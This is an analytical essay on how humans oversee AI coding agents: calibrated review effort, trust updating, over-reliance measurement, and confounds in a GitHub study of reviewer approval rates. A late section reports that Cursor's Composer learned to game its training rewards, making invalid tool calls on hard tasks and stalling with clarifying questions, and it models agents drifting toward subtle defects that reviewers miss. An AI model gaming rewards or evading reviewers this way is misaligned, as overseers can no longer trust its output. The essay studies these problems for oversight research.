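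Lijo tested how a false belief about the error rate affects an AI reviewer, a version of Anthropic's model Claude. The reviewer checked short briefs, each with nine financial figures, and could look up every figure in the companies' filings. In one set of 40 drafts, 30 percent had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it checked every draft and no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. Given the costs stated in the instructions, a full check was worthwhile only if the rate was above 4.5 percent, so skipping it was reasonable for a reviewer that had been told 3 percent.

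Every review ran in a separate session, so the reviewer had no earlier reviews to get used to, and habituation can't explain the hasty approvals. A wrong belief about the agent was enough to produce them. The experiment tested only one AI model, which was told its costs explicitly, so we can't tell from it how strongly people would react to the same information.

### When someone else pays for the mistakes

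Reviewers can also check too little because only part of the time lost to a missed defect is their own. Suppose that, of the ten hours lost to a missed defect, the maintainer loses one and other people lose nine. The maintainer's own break-even defect rate is then 5/50, or 10 percent. If the agent's defect rate is also 10 percent, approving everything unread is best for the maintainer, but the organisation would want twelve minutes of checking on each item.

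*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict more generally. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into verifying the result, but the worker's institution gains and loses different amounts from success and failure than the worker does. In the model, even without any bias or mistaken belief, workers who are poor at verifying can rationally delegate too much and check too little, leaving the institution worse off than it was without AI.

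The change can also be abrupt. If the amount of verification is fixed, the worker's benefit in this model changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. A slight change in the worker's skill or the AI's quality can then make someone switch from doing the work themselves to accepting the AI's version unchecked. A drop in oversight after a minor product update may therefore have nothing to do with a sudden loss of attention.

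Aerossurance favours a proposal by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to stop using the term complacency and ask instead whether the person perceived the risk and whether they were willing to tolerate it. In the search model, perceived risk corresponds to the reviewer's estimate of q, and tolerance depends on the value they put on c. Showing the maintainer an accurate defect rate would correct a mistaken estimate, but it would not change the behaviour of a maintainer who already knows the rate and expects others to fix the defects.

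### Where the model fails

The constant escape rate depends on the assumptions that each item has at most one defect that matters, repairs always work, and the reviewer raises no false alarms and decides in advance how long to look. Lijo calculates that if the reviewer instead stops as soon as they find a defect, the escape rates are 0.84, 0.77 and 0.60 percent for agents with defect rates of 2, 10 and 30 percent. Slightly more defects then escape when the agent is better, even if the reviewer is perfectly calibrated.

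The assumption that the chance of finding a defect stays the same from minute to minute causes larger departures. If obvious defects turn up early and subtle ones take much longer, or if reviewers need time to understand the code before they can find anything, the escape rate changes as the agent changes and the formula for checking time no longer holds. The result that too much trust never makes work slower or better still holds for any relation between time and detection. The assumption also fails for short items. The AI reviewer could cover every figure with nine lookups, and a full check caught every planted error. Reading a ten-line change from beginning to end is similar, so the reviewer's main choice may be whether to read it.

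The time needed to find a defect may also increase as the agent improves. If, as Passi and Singh say, the remaining failures of a reliable agent are harder to notice, then κ goes up as q goes down. Suppose the defect rate falls from 10 to 2 percent while the average time to find a defect doubles to 10 minutes. A calibrated reviewer would now spend only 1.7 minutes on each item and catch 15 percent of the defects. The defects that escape would amount to 1.7 percent of all items, twice as many as before. So even a rising escape rate does not prove that the reviewer has become complacent. The defects could be harder to find, in which case the remedy would be better tools for finding them.

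### Learning the agent's defect rate

An overseer has to estimate the defect rate from experience. The standard way to do this is a Beta-binomial model, which treats a person's initial opinion as if it came from a number of imaginary past cases. Suppose a maintainer expects 10 percent of an agent's pull requests to be defective and holds this opinion with the weight of 20 cases, 2 defective and 18 sound. After auditing n real pull requests and finding k defects, the new estimate is

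(2 + k)/(20 + n)

If 100 thorough audits find 2 defects, the estimated defect rate falls to 4/120, or 3.3 percent, and the best checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 6.8. The overseer is then justified in trusting the agent more, even though the agent has not changed.

One sound pull request lowers the initial estimate from 10 to 9.5 percent, whereas one defective pull request raises it to 14.3 percent. Rare failures are more informative than routine successes, so it matters a great deal whether the overseer notices them. Aerossurance describes a near miss in 2015 at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, when track workers walked back from a site while trains were running. They had done the same thing earlier without incident and assumed it would be fine again. A single walk would probably end safely even if the practice were quite dangerous, so the earlier one should have changed their estimate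 of the risk very little.

Lijo uses a conventional statistical standard to decide how many clean audits would justify ending the checks. If an agent's true defect rate were 0.85 percent, the chance of auditing k items without finding a defect would be (1 − 0.0085)^k, which falls below 5 percent after 352 items. The maintainer with the initial estimate of 10 percent could stop after 216 clean audits, when their estimate would reach the break-even rate and further checking would, on average, no longer be worthwhile. Requiring 352 audits gives more certainty that the defect rate is low, and that requirement rises to about 560 if one of the audits finds a defect.

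A developer who answers a hundred prompts a day could collect 352 cases in less than a week. A maintainer who reviews three pull requests a week would need more than two years, and the vendor would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. Those 352 cases would also cover only one kind of task. For most kinds of code review, one maintainer will never gather enough evidence alone to justify approving work unread at these stakes, but several who pooled their audits might.

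Audits can also miss defects. Suppose the maintainer spends 4.3 minutes on each pull request and, at that pace, catches 58 percent of defects. If 352 such reviews find no defects, the maintainer can conclude only that the defect rate is below about 1.5 percent, which is still well above break-even.

Besides catching defects, each check improves the estimate used for later decisions. The formula for V* leaves out this benefit, so a calibrated overseer would check somewhat more than the formula implies, especially with a new agent or after a major update.

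### How missed defects justify less checking

An overseer who misses a defect usually records a success. Suppose a maintainer estimates an agent's defect rate as the share of its pull requests in which they found a defect, and sets each quarter's checking time by the previous quarter's estimate. The agent's true defect rate stays at 2 percent, and the maintainer's initial estimate is correct.

In the first quarter, they spend 4.3 minutes on each pull request and catch 58 percent of the defects, so the recorded defect rate is 1.15 percent. That rate justifies only 1.5 minutes per pull request in the second quarter, so they catch 27 percent of the defects and record a rate of 0.53 percent. Because the new rate is below the break-even rate, they stop checking in the third quarter. The record now shows no defects, and approval has risen from 98.8 to 100 percent, although the agent has not improved.

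The loop does much less harm if the agent produces more defects. With a true defect rate of 10 percent, the maintainer's estimate settles at about 9.1 percent, and they check for half a minute less than they should. If the true rate is below about 3.4 percent, which is four times the break-even rate in this version of the model, no amount of checking finds enough defects to seem worthwhile to a maintainer who doesn't count the ones they miss. A maintainer who averages over their whole history reaches the same result more slowly.

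Even with the worse agent, a temporary lapse can start the collapse. Say the maintainer has a busy quarter and looks at each pull request for only twenty seconds. They catch 6 percent of the defects and record a defect rate of 0.64 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. If they take the recorded rate as the true one, they will see no reason to go back to careful reviewing once they have time. Habituation could start the collapse in the same way.

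With a 2 percent defect rate, a maintainer who stops checking loses only about 2.5 minutes more per pull request, on average, than one who follows the best policy. If an update later raises the defect rate to 10 percent, that loss grows to nearly 42 minutes per pull request, and a maintainer who no longer checks has no way to notice the change until the damage appears.

The overseer can work out the true defect rate by dividing the rate they observe by their catch rate, the share of defects they catch. In the first quarter, 1.15 percent divided by 0.58 gives 2 percent. But people don't know their own catch rate, so someone would have to measure it separately, or thoroughly audit a random sample even when the record looks perfect. Telling approvers about defects they missed would also help.

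### How people actually update

People seem to learn about AI systems more slowly than they would if they followed the Beta-binomial model. In the experiment behind *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 participants worked through ten items in each of three tasks with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time on grammar checking, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about pictures. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

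The researchers also asked participants beforehand what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Their responses showed how much weight each person put on their initial opinion, so the researchers could calculate how much a consistent Bayesian with that opinion would change their belief. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only by about half as much, with a ratio of 0.52 in the main analysis.

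If the maintainer with the initial estimate of 10 percent did the same, 100 audits with 2 defects would lower their estimate to about 6.5 percent, when it should be 3.3 percent. They would check each pull request for about 10 minutes, three minutes longer than necessary, for a net loss of less than a minute each. Learning slowly about a good agent therefore wastes little time, but it is more worrying if the agent gets worse.

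Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks. Those who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. The researchers treat this as irrational, since the AI's accuracy in one task revealed nothing about its accuracy in the next. Outside the laboratory, some carry-over is reasonable, because a model that writes good tests is probably also better than average at fixing bugs. It becomes a problem when a maintainer extends trust from hundreds of routine changes to the few that affect security, where they have hardly any evidence.

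These participants had an advantage over most overseers because they learned the correct answer every time. They also chose whether to rely on the AI before they saw its answer, which is closer to deciding whether to review at all than to judging finished work. With only ten items per task, the experiment could not show whether people eventually catch up. It does suggest that slow updating will not protect an overseer from the loop, since someone who adjusts their trust only half as much as a false record implies is still misled by it.

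### Separating over-reliance from poor discrimination

An overseer can hold an accurate view of the agent overall and still approve the wrong items. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker to separate this problem from misjudging the agent overall. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own initial judgement. The appropriate level of reliance is what the ideal decision-maker would show with the same information.

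Suppose an overseer and an agent disagree in 100 cases, and exactly one of them is right each time. In 60 of the cases, the available evidence favors the agent, which is right 90 percent of the time. In the other 40, the evidence favors the overseer, and the agent is right only 20 percent of the time. Always following the agent would give 62 right answers, and always following the overseer would give 38. An ideal decision-maker would use the evidence to follow the agent in the first 60 cases and the overseer in the other 40. This would give 86 right answers, 24 more than always following the agent.

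If the overseer instead follows the agent 80 times, in 55 of the cases where the evidence supports it and 25 where it doesn't, they get 67 right. Following it in the best 80 cases would get 74 right. Guo and colleagues call the 12-point gap between 86 and 74 reliance loss, which comes from following the agent too often. The 7-point gap between 74 and 67 is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both as shares of the 24 points available, which gives 50 and 29 percent.

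The distinction resembles the one between threshold and sensitivity, but it measures each failing by the loss it causes. It also helps explain two findings in earlier research that seem to conflict, because poor discrimination can produce both at once. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow it more. But researchers who examine the errors often find people accepting bad advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

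In the example, an overseer who followed the agent in 60 randomly chosen cases would have the appropriate level of reliance and no reliance loss. But they would get only about 52 of the 100 cases right, fewer than if they always followed the agent. So an approval rate that matches the agent's true quality isn't evidence that anyone is reading the work.

Applying the framework requires the correct answers and a record of what the overseer thought before seeing the agent's output. Experimenters can collect both by having participants do each task alone first. Maintainers rarely write their own version of a change before reading the agent's, so an organisation would have to arrange this for a sample of tasks. The framework's ideal decision-maker also takes in all the available information without spending any time or effort. A maintainer who sensibly spends four minutes on a pull request from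 a good agent will miss things that an hour's study would reveal, and the difference counts as discrimination loss. To decide whether that loss is complacency, the organisation has to judge how much the maintainer's time is worth.

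## Following the same reviewers over time

An organisation that keeps its review records can look for changes in its reviewers without grading any of the work. The crudest way is to compare all the decisions from one month with those from another. Suppose one maintainer approves 40 percent of an agent's pull requests and a colleague approves 80 percent. In January each reviews 50, so the overall approval rate is 60 percent. In July the stricter maintainer reviews 20 and the colleague reviews 80, so the overall rate rises to 72 percent, although neither reviewer's own rate has changed.

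Comparing experienced reviewers with inexperienced ones has a similar problem. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey with 239 usable responses, found that people trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. The gap was slightly smaller among those who had reviewed more AI-written changes (correlation −0.13). Exposure may have built their trust, or people who already trusted AI agents may have reviewed more of their work. Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found no sign that general code review experience narrowed a similar gap.

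A panel, which is data that follow the same people over several periods, lets an analyst compare each reviewer with their own earlier record. A regression usually does this by giving each person a separate baseline, called a fixed effect, to account for traits that stay constant, such as natural strictness or long experience. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study how AI tools affected developers' output at one company. Early adopters had already been submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have attributed this existing difference to the tools.

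Fixed effects remove only what stays constant for each person. Comparing a maintainer with their earlier self cancels out their usual catch rate and false-rejection rate, but a change in their approval rate could still come from a change in either the agent's defect rate or the maintainer. A panel can therefore show that individual people are approving more, which the monthly totals can't, but explaining why takes further evidence.

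### The GitHub study

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents submitted on the code-hosting site GitHub by 1 August 2025. It includes reviews and comments for 33,596 of these, all in fairly popular projects. Yu and colleagues used the dataset to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. These people wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025, with a median of 17 per person.

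Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and split them at the midpoint. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the early halves to 36.8 percent in the late ones. When they divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, approval rose from 27.9 percent in the first group to 42.4 percent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. These figures count every review equally, so people who reviewed a lot influence them more. Counting every person equally gives a rise from 30.5 to 36.6 percent. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent became less approving and 20 percent didn't change.

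Reviewers also wrote fewer inline comments, which are remarks attached to particular lines of code. These fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last groups, a drop of 22 percent. People whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate barely changed wrote about as many as before. The median time from the opening of a pull request to the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

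Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The number of changed lines per pull request stayed flat, so the agents weren't submitting smaller changes. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, which suggested that the cause wasn't an improvement in one agent.

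They concluded that the pattern fits habituation under a growing workload better than it fits warranted trust alone. They acknowledged that they had not measured the agents' code quality directly, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

### What the study counts as an approval

On GitHub, a reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or leave comments without a verdict. The study's approval rate is the share of reviews that end in approval, not the share of pull requests that someone approves. A maintainer who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has an approval rate of one in three, even though they approved the only pull request they reviewed.

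If every pull request ended in exactly one approval, a rise in the approval rate from 30.1 to 36.8 percent would mean that reviews per pull request fell from about 3.3 to 2.7. The whole increase could come from an agent getting things right in fewer rounds, without any reviewer becoming laxer, or from reviewers no longer bothering to ask for a second round of corrections.

The number of rounds varies a lot between agents. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, analysed 7,156 pull requests from the same dataset and found 4.94 reviews per pull request for GitHub Copilot and 1.39 for OpenAI's Codex. Projects eventually merged 69 percent of the pull requests in this sample, so an approval rate of 30 percent per review doesn't mean that reviewers turned down the other 70 percent.

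Copilot had the largest and clearest rise in the GitHub study, 9.1 points among 241 repeat reviewers. But Pinna and colleagues found that the share of Copilot's pull requests that projects merged stayed roughly level from week to week. If reviewers were letting through work they once would have rejected, you might expect that share to rise. Fewer rounds of review per pull request would explain both results. Alternatively, strict newcomers may have kept joining, hiding the change among people who had been reviewing for longer.

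The study period is also shorter than it seems. Copilot's pull requests appear in Pinna and colleagues' sample only from 19 May 2025, and Codex's from 16 May. Most of the 400 reviewers had Copilot work to review, and that part of their record covers at most eleven weeks. The early and late halves may be only a few weeks apart, so comparing them gives weak evidence about what happens over many months.

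### Whether fewer comments mean less scrutiny

The drop in comments is the study's main evidence for habituation. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers whose trust was warranted would approve more but inspect the work as deeply as before. But a well-calibrated reviewer also checks less as an agent improves, so approving more and inspecting less could be a correct response to better work.

The number of comments can also fall because there are fewer faults, even if reviewers check just as carefully. Suppose a maintainer writes two comments on every defective pull request they catch and none on the others. If 30 percent of pull requests are defective and the maintainer catches 80 percent of those, they write 48 comments per hundred pull requests. If the defect rate falls to 20 percent and the maintainer still catches 80 percent, they write 32.

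The rise in approvals could account for nearly all of the drop in comments. The share of reviews that were not approvals fell from 72.1 percent in the first experience group to 57.6 percent in the last. If reviewers left inline comments only when they didn't approve, and averaged the same number of comments in those reviews throughout, the overall average would have fallen from 1.01 to 0.81 comments per review, compared with the actual drop to 0.79.

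This calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because people do sometimes comment on work they approve, and it leaves part of the drop in words unexplained. But it shows that more approvals and fewer comments are not independent signs of laxity. The correlation of −0.56 between the rise in a reviewer's approvals and the change in their comments comes partly from how reviews are classified, since a comment-only review is by definition not an approval.

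The longer delays are a poor measure of reading time. Each delay is counted from when the agent opens the pull request, so it includes time in a queue, nights and weekends, and any time the agent spent on corrections before a later round. If two maintainers each started reading after a day's wait, and one read for ten minutes and the other for ten seconds, their delays would be almost the same.

### What the controls rule out

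The study's strongest check is its comparison with human-written work. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved in 30.7 percent of reviews of agents' work and 37.8 percent of reviews of people's work. By June, their approval rate was about ten percentage points higher for agents' work than for people's. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about everything, but it doesn't distinguish warranted trust from habituation. Reviewers could have learned that agents' work was good or become used to agents in particular, and neither would raise approval of human work.

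Part of the monthly trend may also come from a change in which agents did the work. Devin was the only one of the five agents with work in Pinna and colleagues' sample in January, and by July most of the work came from Copilot and Codex. Similarly, approval of human work could have fallen because developers gave their simpler jobs to agents and kept the harder ones.

The comparison across agents is weaker. It includes 108 people who reviewed at least two agents, but only 75 reviewer-agent pairs had the five reviews needed to measure a change. Most of these people therefore contributed one agent or none, so the data can't show that someone who became more lenient with Copilot also became more lenient with Devin. Even if the data did show this, similar increases could mean that several agents improved at once, because the vendors updated all four main agents during 2025.

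Even a ten-line change can contain a serious defect, so size doesn't determine quality. If changes stay the same size over time, that rules out one way the work might have become easier, but their quality may still have improved. Pinna and colleagues found that the share of Devin's pull requests that projects merged rose from about 60 to 80 percent over 32 weeks, even though new features, which projects accept less often than documentation, made up a growing share of its work. They don't claim to know why. Devin may have improved, or reviewers may have become laxer.

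### Tenure, date and start date

For any one reviewer, a panel can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of calendar time, because tenure is the current date minus the start date, and the two increase together. Panels are meant to help separate these effects because approval that rises with tenure probably reflects a change in the reviewer, whereas approval that rises with the calendar date may reflect a change in the agent.

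Sociologists and demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem. They may want to know whether someone's opinions changed because the person got older, because the times changed or because of the generation they were born into. Age is the current year minus the year of birth, so no dataset can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. For overseers, the equivalents of age, period and birth cohort are tenure, calendar date and start date.

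Suppose a reviewer's approval rate follows

Approval = a + β × tenure + γ × date

where a is the person's baseline, β is the effect of a month of tenure and γ is the effect of a month on the calendar. Because tenure is date minus start, this is the same as

Approval = (a − β × start) + (β + γ) × date

We can estimate only the sum of the tenure and calendar effects, β + γ. If a maintainer's approval rate rises by 2 points a month, the whole rise may come from tenure, or all of it may come from calendar time. Tenure could also add 5 points while calendar time subtracts 3, as might happen if the reviewer were getting laxer while the agent's work was getting worse.

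Even a large number of reviewers with different start dates doesn't solve this. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021), which deals with the same problem in economics, gives an example of two units that start a programme at different times and grow along parallel straight lines. The programme may have done nothing, and the growth may be a trend shared by units that began at different levels. Or all the growth may depend on how long it has been since each unit started. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, because any straight-line effect of time since the start can be replaced by a shared trend and a different baseline for each unit.

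The bends in the curve are more informative. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) notes that researchers have known since at least 1983 that they can estimate the non-linear parts of the three effects without extra assumptions, but not the linear parts. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (Okubo, 2026) works out what this means for surveys that interview the same people repeatedly, where being interviewed can change later answers.

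For example, one group of reviewers might start in January and another in April. During April, the new group's approval rate rises by 6 percentage points and the January group's by 1. If changes in the agent affect both groups equally, the first month of tenure must add 5 points more than the fourth. But we still can't tell how much either month adds, because many pairs of effects differ by 5 points.

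| Effect of the calendar in April | Effect of the first month of tenure | Effect of the fourth month of tenure |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +5 | 0 |
| +6 | 0 | −5 |
| −2 | +8 | +3 |

In the top row, reviewers adjust at first and then stop changing, while the agent slowly improves. In the middle row, the agent improves fast and experienced reviewers become stricter. In the bottom row, the agent gets worse and all reviewers become more lenient.

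An analyst can choose between the rows only by adding an assumption. One assumption Okubo considers is that the effect of tenure levels off after a certain point. If it has leveled off by the fourth month, the top row is correct. A plateau is plausible for someone learning how good an agent is, because each new case changes their estimate less than the last. But Okubo notes that the panel alone can't confirm a plateau, because a plateau and an effect that grows by the same amount every month are both straight lines.

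Separating tenure from the date would still leave open whether rising approval reflects warranted trust or habituation. Approval rises with tenure both when reviewers learn that a good agent is better than they first thought and when they habituate. The effect of the date also mixes causes, such as improvements in the agent and a new manager who wants changes merged faster.

### The study's regressions

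Yu and colleagues tried to separate experience from calendar time by fitting a regression for each reviewer. They excluded 52 reviewers who never approved anything and 5 who always did, leaving 343. Each regression predicted approval from the number of reviews the reviewer had already done and the number of days since 1 January. The average coefficient was +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for calendar time, and they concluded that experience drives the trend.

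The two numbers are comparable only if Yu and colleagues standardised the variables (put both on a common scale), which the paper doesn't mention. If they didn't, +0.11 is the effect of one more review and −0.007 is the effect of one more day, both in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of approval). The effects would cancel out for someone who does one review every 16 days. For someone who does one every four or five days, calendar time would offset more than a quarter of the effect of experience, which is more than "little".

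Judging by the size of the coefficients, the variables may well have been standardised, although this isn't reported. In unstandardised units, a reviewer who starts at an approval rate of 30 percent and does the median 17 reviews over 60 days would reach about 62 percent, a far larger rise than was observed in the group as a whole. With standardised variables, experience alone would take the same reviewer to about 38 percent, which is more realistic. Another possibility is that a few extreme estimates distorted the average. Someone with 17 reviews and an approval rate of 30 percent has only about five approvals, which is very little data for estimating two effects.

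The signs of the coefficients don't depend on the units. Experience had a positive coefficient for 65 percent of the reviewers, and calendar time had one for 46 percent. This is better evidence that approval goes up with the number of reviews, but it relies on variation in how fast people worked. If someone does exactly two reviews a week, their review count and the date rise together, and the regression can't separate their effects.

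### Uneven pace, staggered starts and release dates

When someone reviews at an uneven pace, it is easier to separate the effect of doing more reviews from the effect of time passing. Suppose a maintainer reviews ten pull requests in a week, none for a month and then ten more. If the approval rate climbs within each busy week but doesn't change over the break, the number of reviews matters more than the date. If it jumps over the break, something else changed in the meantime. Okubo shows that researchers can use the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, to separate effects that build up with each interview from those that build up with each month. They can do this because the survey interviews households for four months, stops for eight and then interviews them for another four.

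The survey's staff fix that schedule in advance, but maintainers have busy weeks for reasons that may also affect approval. A team might give an agent a batch of easy jobs, or a new model might prompt everyone to try it. The maintainer then reviews more work, has less time for each item and perhaps sees better code. The regression would attribute some of the combined effect on approval to experience.

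Staggered start dates also allow a comparison between groups of newcomers. If people who start in January approve 28 percent of the agent's work in their first week, and people who start in July approve 38 percent in theirs, tenure can't explain the difference because both groups are new. Changes in the agent might explain it if the groups are otherwise alike. They may not be, since enthusiasts often adopt a tool before sceptics do. Okubo suggests comparing newcomers on characteristics that the experience being studied can't have changed. For reviewers, these could include years of programming or how often they approved human-written work before they saw any from an agent.

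Economists often solve this problem by using a comparison group that never receives the treatment. A study by He and colleagues used 113 developers who never adopted AI tools to estimate how output would have changed without the tools. This method doesn't work as well for approval rates, because people who never review an agent's work have no approval rate for it. They therefore can't show how the agent's improvement would have affected a reviewer who stayed the same. Human-written pull requests can reveal a general change in a project's standards, but not a change in the agent.

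A new model release is more promising because it can change the agent overnight, while each reviewer's tenure grows by only a day. An immediate jump in approval among both new and experienced reviewers would be hard to attribute to habituation, though it might reflect publicity about the new model instead of better code. If reviewers are slow to notice the improvement, approval could rise gradually over the following weeks and look just like an effect of tenure.

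Reviewers also often first see a new model's work some time after its release. The company that He and colleagues studied did not record which model each developer was using, so the researchers could treat a release only as the earliest month in which anyone might have been exposed to the model. They also declined to estimate a direct effect of the company's order to use AI, because everyone received it on the same date and its effect could not be separated from that of anything else that changed across the organisation at that time. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018) makes the general point that within a group that starts together, time since the start and calendar time increase together.

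Some agents change too often for this approach. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the makers of the code editor Cursor can release a new version of their model Composer as often as every five hours. An analyst would see a smooth trend with no clear before and after. To get round this, an organisation could keep one group of reviewers on a frozen version of the agent for a few months, or at least record which version wrote each pull request.

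### Who stays and who leaves

People who distrust an agent may stop using it. If they approved less than others from the beginning, their departure raises the overall approval rate but doesn't affect a comparison of each remaining reviewer's approval rate with their own earlier rate. That comparison is biased if people leave because their opinion of the agent has changed.

Suppose 200 people start reviewing an agent. If all of them continued, half would become 10 points more approving over time and half 10 points less, so the average change would be zero. But only 80 of the first group and 40 of the second stay long enough for researchers to count them. Among these 120, approval rises by 3.3 points on average, and two thirds become more lenient. Yu and colleagues found a similar split. Among people whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 65 percent became more lenient. The study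 included only people with at least ten reviews, which left 400 of the 2,494 people in the data.

No one seems to have measured how much of this happened among the 400, but projects do give up on agents fairly often. Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, tracked projects that had set up GitHub's automation to run a coding agent, mostly to review changes and sort incoming requests. They estimate that 10 percent no longer had a detectable setup after a month, 20 percent after three months and 44 percent after a year. Not all of these cases reflect lost trust in the agent. Some removals happened across dozens of related projects at once, which suggests a single organisation's decision, and other projects may have moved the agent where the researchers couldn't detect it. An analyst could check for selective dropout by comparing the last few reviews of people who left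 with those of people who stayed.

### What changes in the reviewer's work

The mix of tasks can change even if the agent and the reviewer don't. Pinna and colleagues found that projects merged 82.1 percent of agents' documentation changes but only 66.1 percent of their new features. At those rates, an agent whose work went from 30 percent documentation and 70 percent features to 60 and 40 percent would see its acceptance rate rise from 70.9 to 75.7 percent. In the GitHub data, the mix seems to have moved the other way for Copilot and Devin, the two agents with the most repeat reviewers. Features' share of their work rose by 8.1 and 9.8 points, respectively, which should have lowered approval. Broad task categories can still hide large differences between tasks, because a new feature might be a button or a payment system.

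Workload can reduce checking without any change in trust. A reviewer who has an hour a day and needs five minutes on average to find a defect can spend 12 minutes on each of five pull requests and, in Lijo's model, catch 91 percent of defects. With fifteen pull requests, the reviewer has 4 minutes for each and catches 55 percent. If a tenth of the work is defective, the approval rate rises from 90.9 to 94.5 percent, and missed defects rise from 0.9 to 4.5 percent of all items. Hiring another reviewer would reverse these increases, but it might do nothing if the first reviewer had habituated.

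Tools meant to reduce reviewers' workload don't necessarily do so. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests and 14 percent more comments on each. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled. In the GitHub study, longer delays are consistent with a growing backlog. But a backlog should also make reviewers hurry through human-written work, and they didn't approve more of it. Workload could explain the difference only if reviewers hurried mainly through the agents' pull requests.

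A change in defaults can alter which decisions reach a person. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code, which now goes back to asking the developer only if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A developer who used to approve nearly every prompt now sees mostly prompts from sessions that have run into trouble, and may reject more of them without having become more careful. Following the same developer over time doesn't rule this out, because the prompts that developer sees have changed. Enterprise customers kept the old default for a while, so their approval rates over the same weeks could serve as a comparison.

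Users also change their own settings as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom. The approval prompts that users still see therefore differ with experience, even if the product's defaults never change.

### Agents that learn what reviewers accept

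An agent can also adapt to the people who review it. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' reactions to Composer into rewards for training the next version. In a test against the previous approach, users kept the agent's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. You would see these changes if the agent had improved, but also if it had become better at avoiding complaints.

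Composer did learn some tricks of this kind. At one point training discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an artificial benchmark, since they are trying to get something done. That is reasonable for faults that users notice within an hour or so, but a hidden security flaw may not affect their reaction.

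Suppose that out of a hundred pull requests, eight have an obvious defect and two have a subtle one. The reviewer catches 90 percent of the obvious defects and 20 percent of the subtle ones, and never rejects sound work. Training on reviewers' reactions then reduces the obvious defects to two, while the subtle ones increase to four. The total falls from ten to six, and the reviewer's approval rate rises from 92.4 to 97.4 percent. But escaped defects rise from 2.4 to 3.4 per hundred pull requests, and the overall catch rate drops from 76 to 43 percent, even though the reviewer still catches the same share of each kind. The extra approvals are not warranted, although the agent's work has fewer defects and the reviewer has not habituated.

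### Follow-up and conflicting evidence

The closest thing to a replication is *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), by some of the same researchers. It reanalysed the 400 reviewers and again found a rise in approval, from 30.5 to 36.6 percent. Because it used the same people and reviews, it confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the pattern occurs elsewhere. The regression coefficients are also the same, and the paper again doesn't mention standardising.

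The new analysis checked whether the wording of 10,104 inline comments became shorter, vaguer or more repetitive as reviewers gained experience, as it might if they were reviewing out of habit. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first experience group and 17.5 in the last, and there was no steady decline in how varied, specific or actionable the comments were. People left fewer comments per review, but those comments were about as informative as before. This would happen if careful reviewers were finding fewer faults, but also if people read some pull requests properly and approved the rest unread.

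A more sensitive method did find that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict. The changes went in different directions for different people, and the mix of topics also shifted, so some of the difference may just reflect different code. Yu and colleagues' follow-up reports no clear trend in approval of human-written work over the period, whereas the original paper reported a decline. Both results are evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient overall, but the original claim that they became stricter with people as they relaxed with agents now looks less well supported.

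In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report a trend that they say runs opposite to the GitHub study. Among merged pull requests written by agents, the share with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. The two results can both be true, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a pull request, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers decided. Projects could be reviewing more of the agents' work while each reviewer looks less closely.

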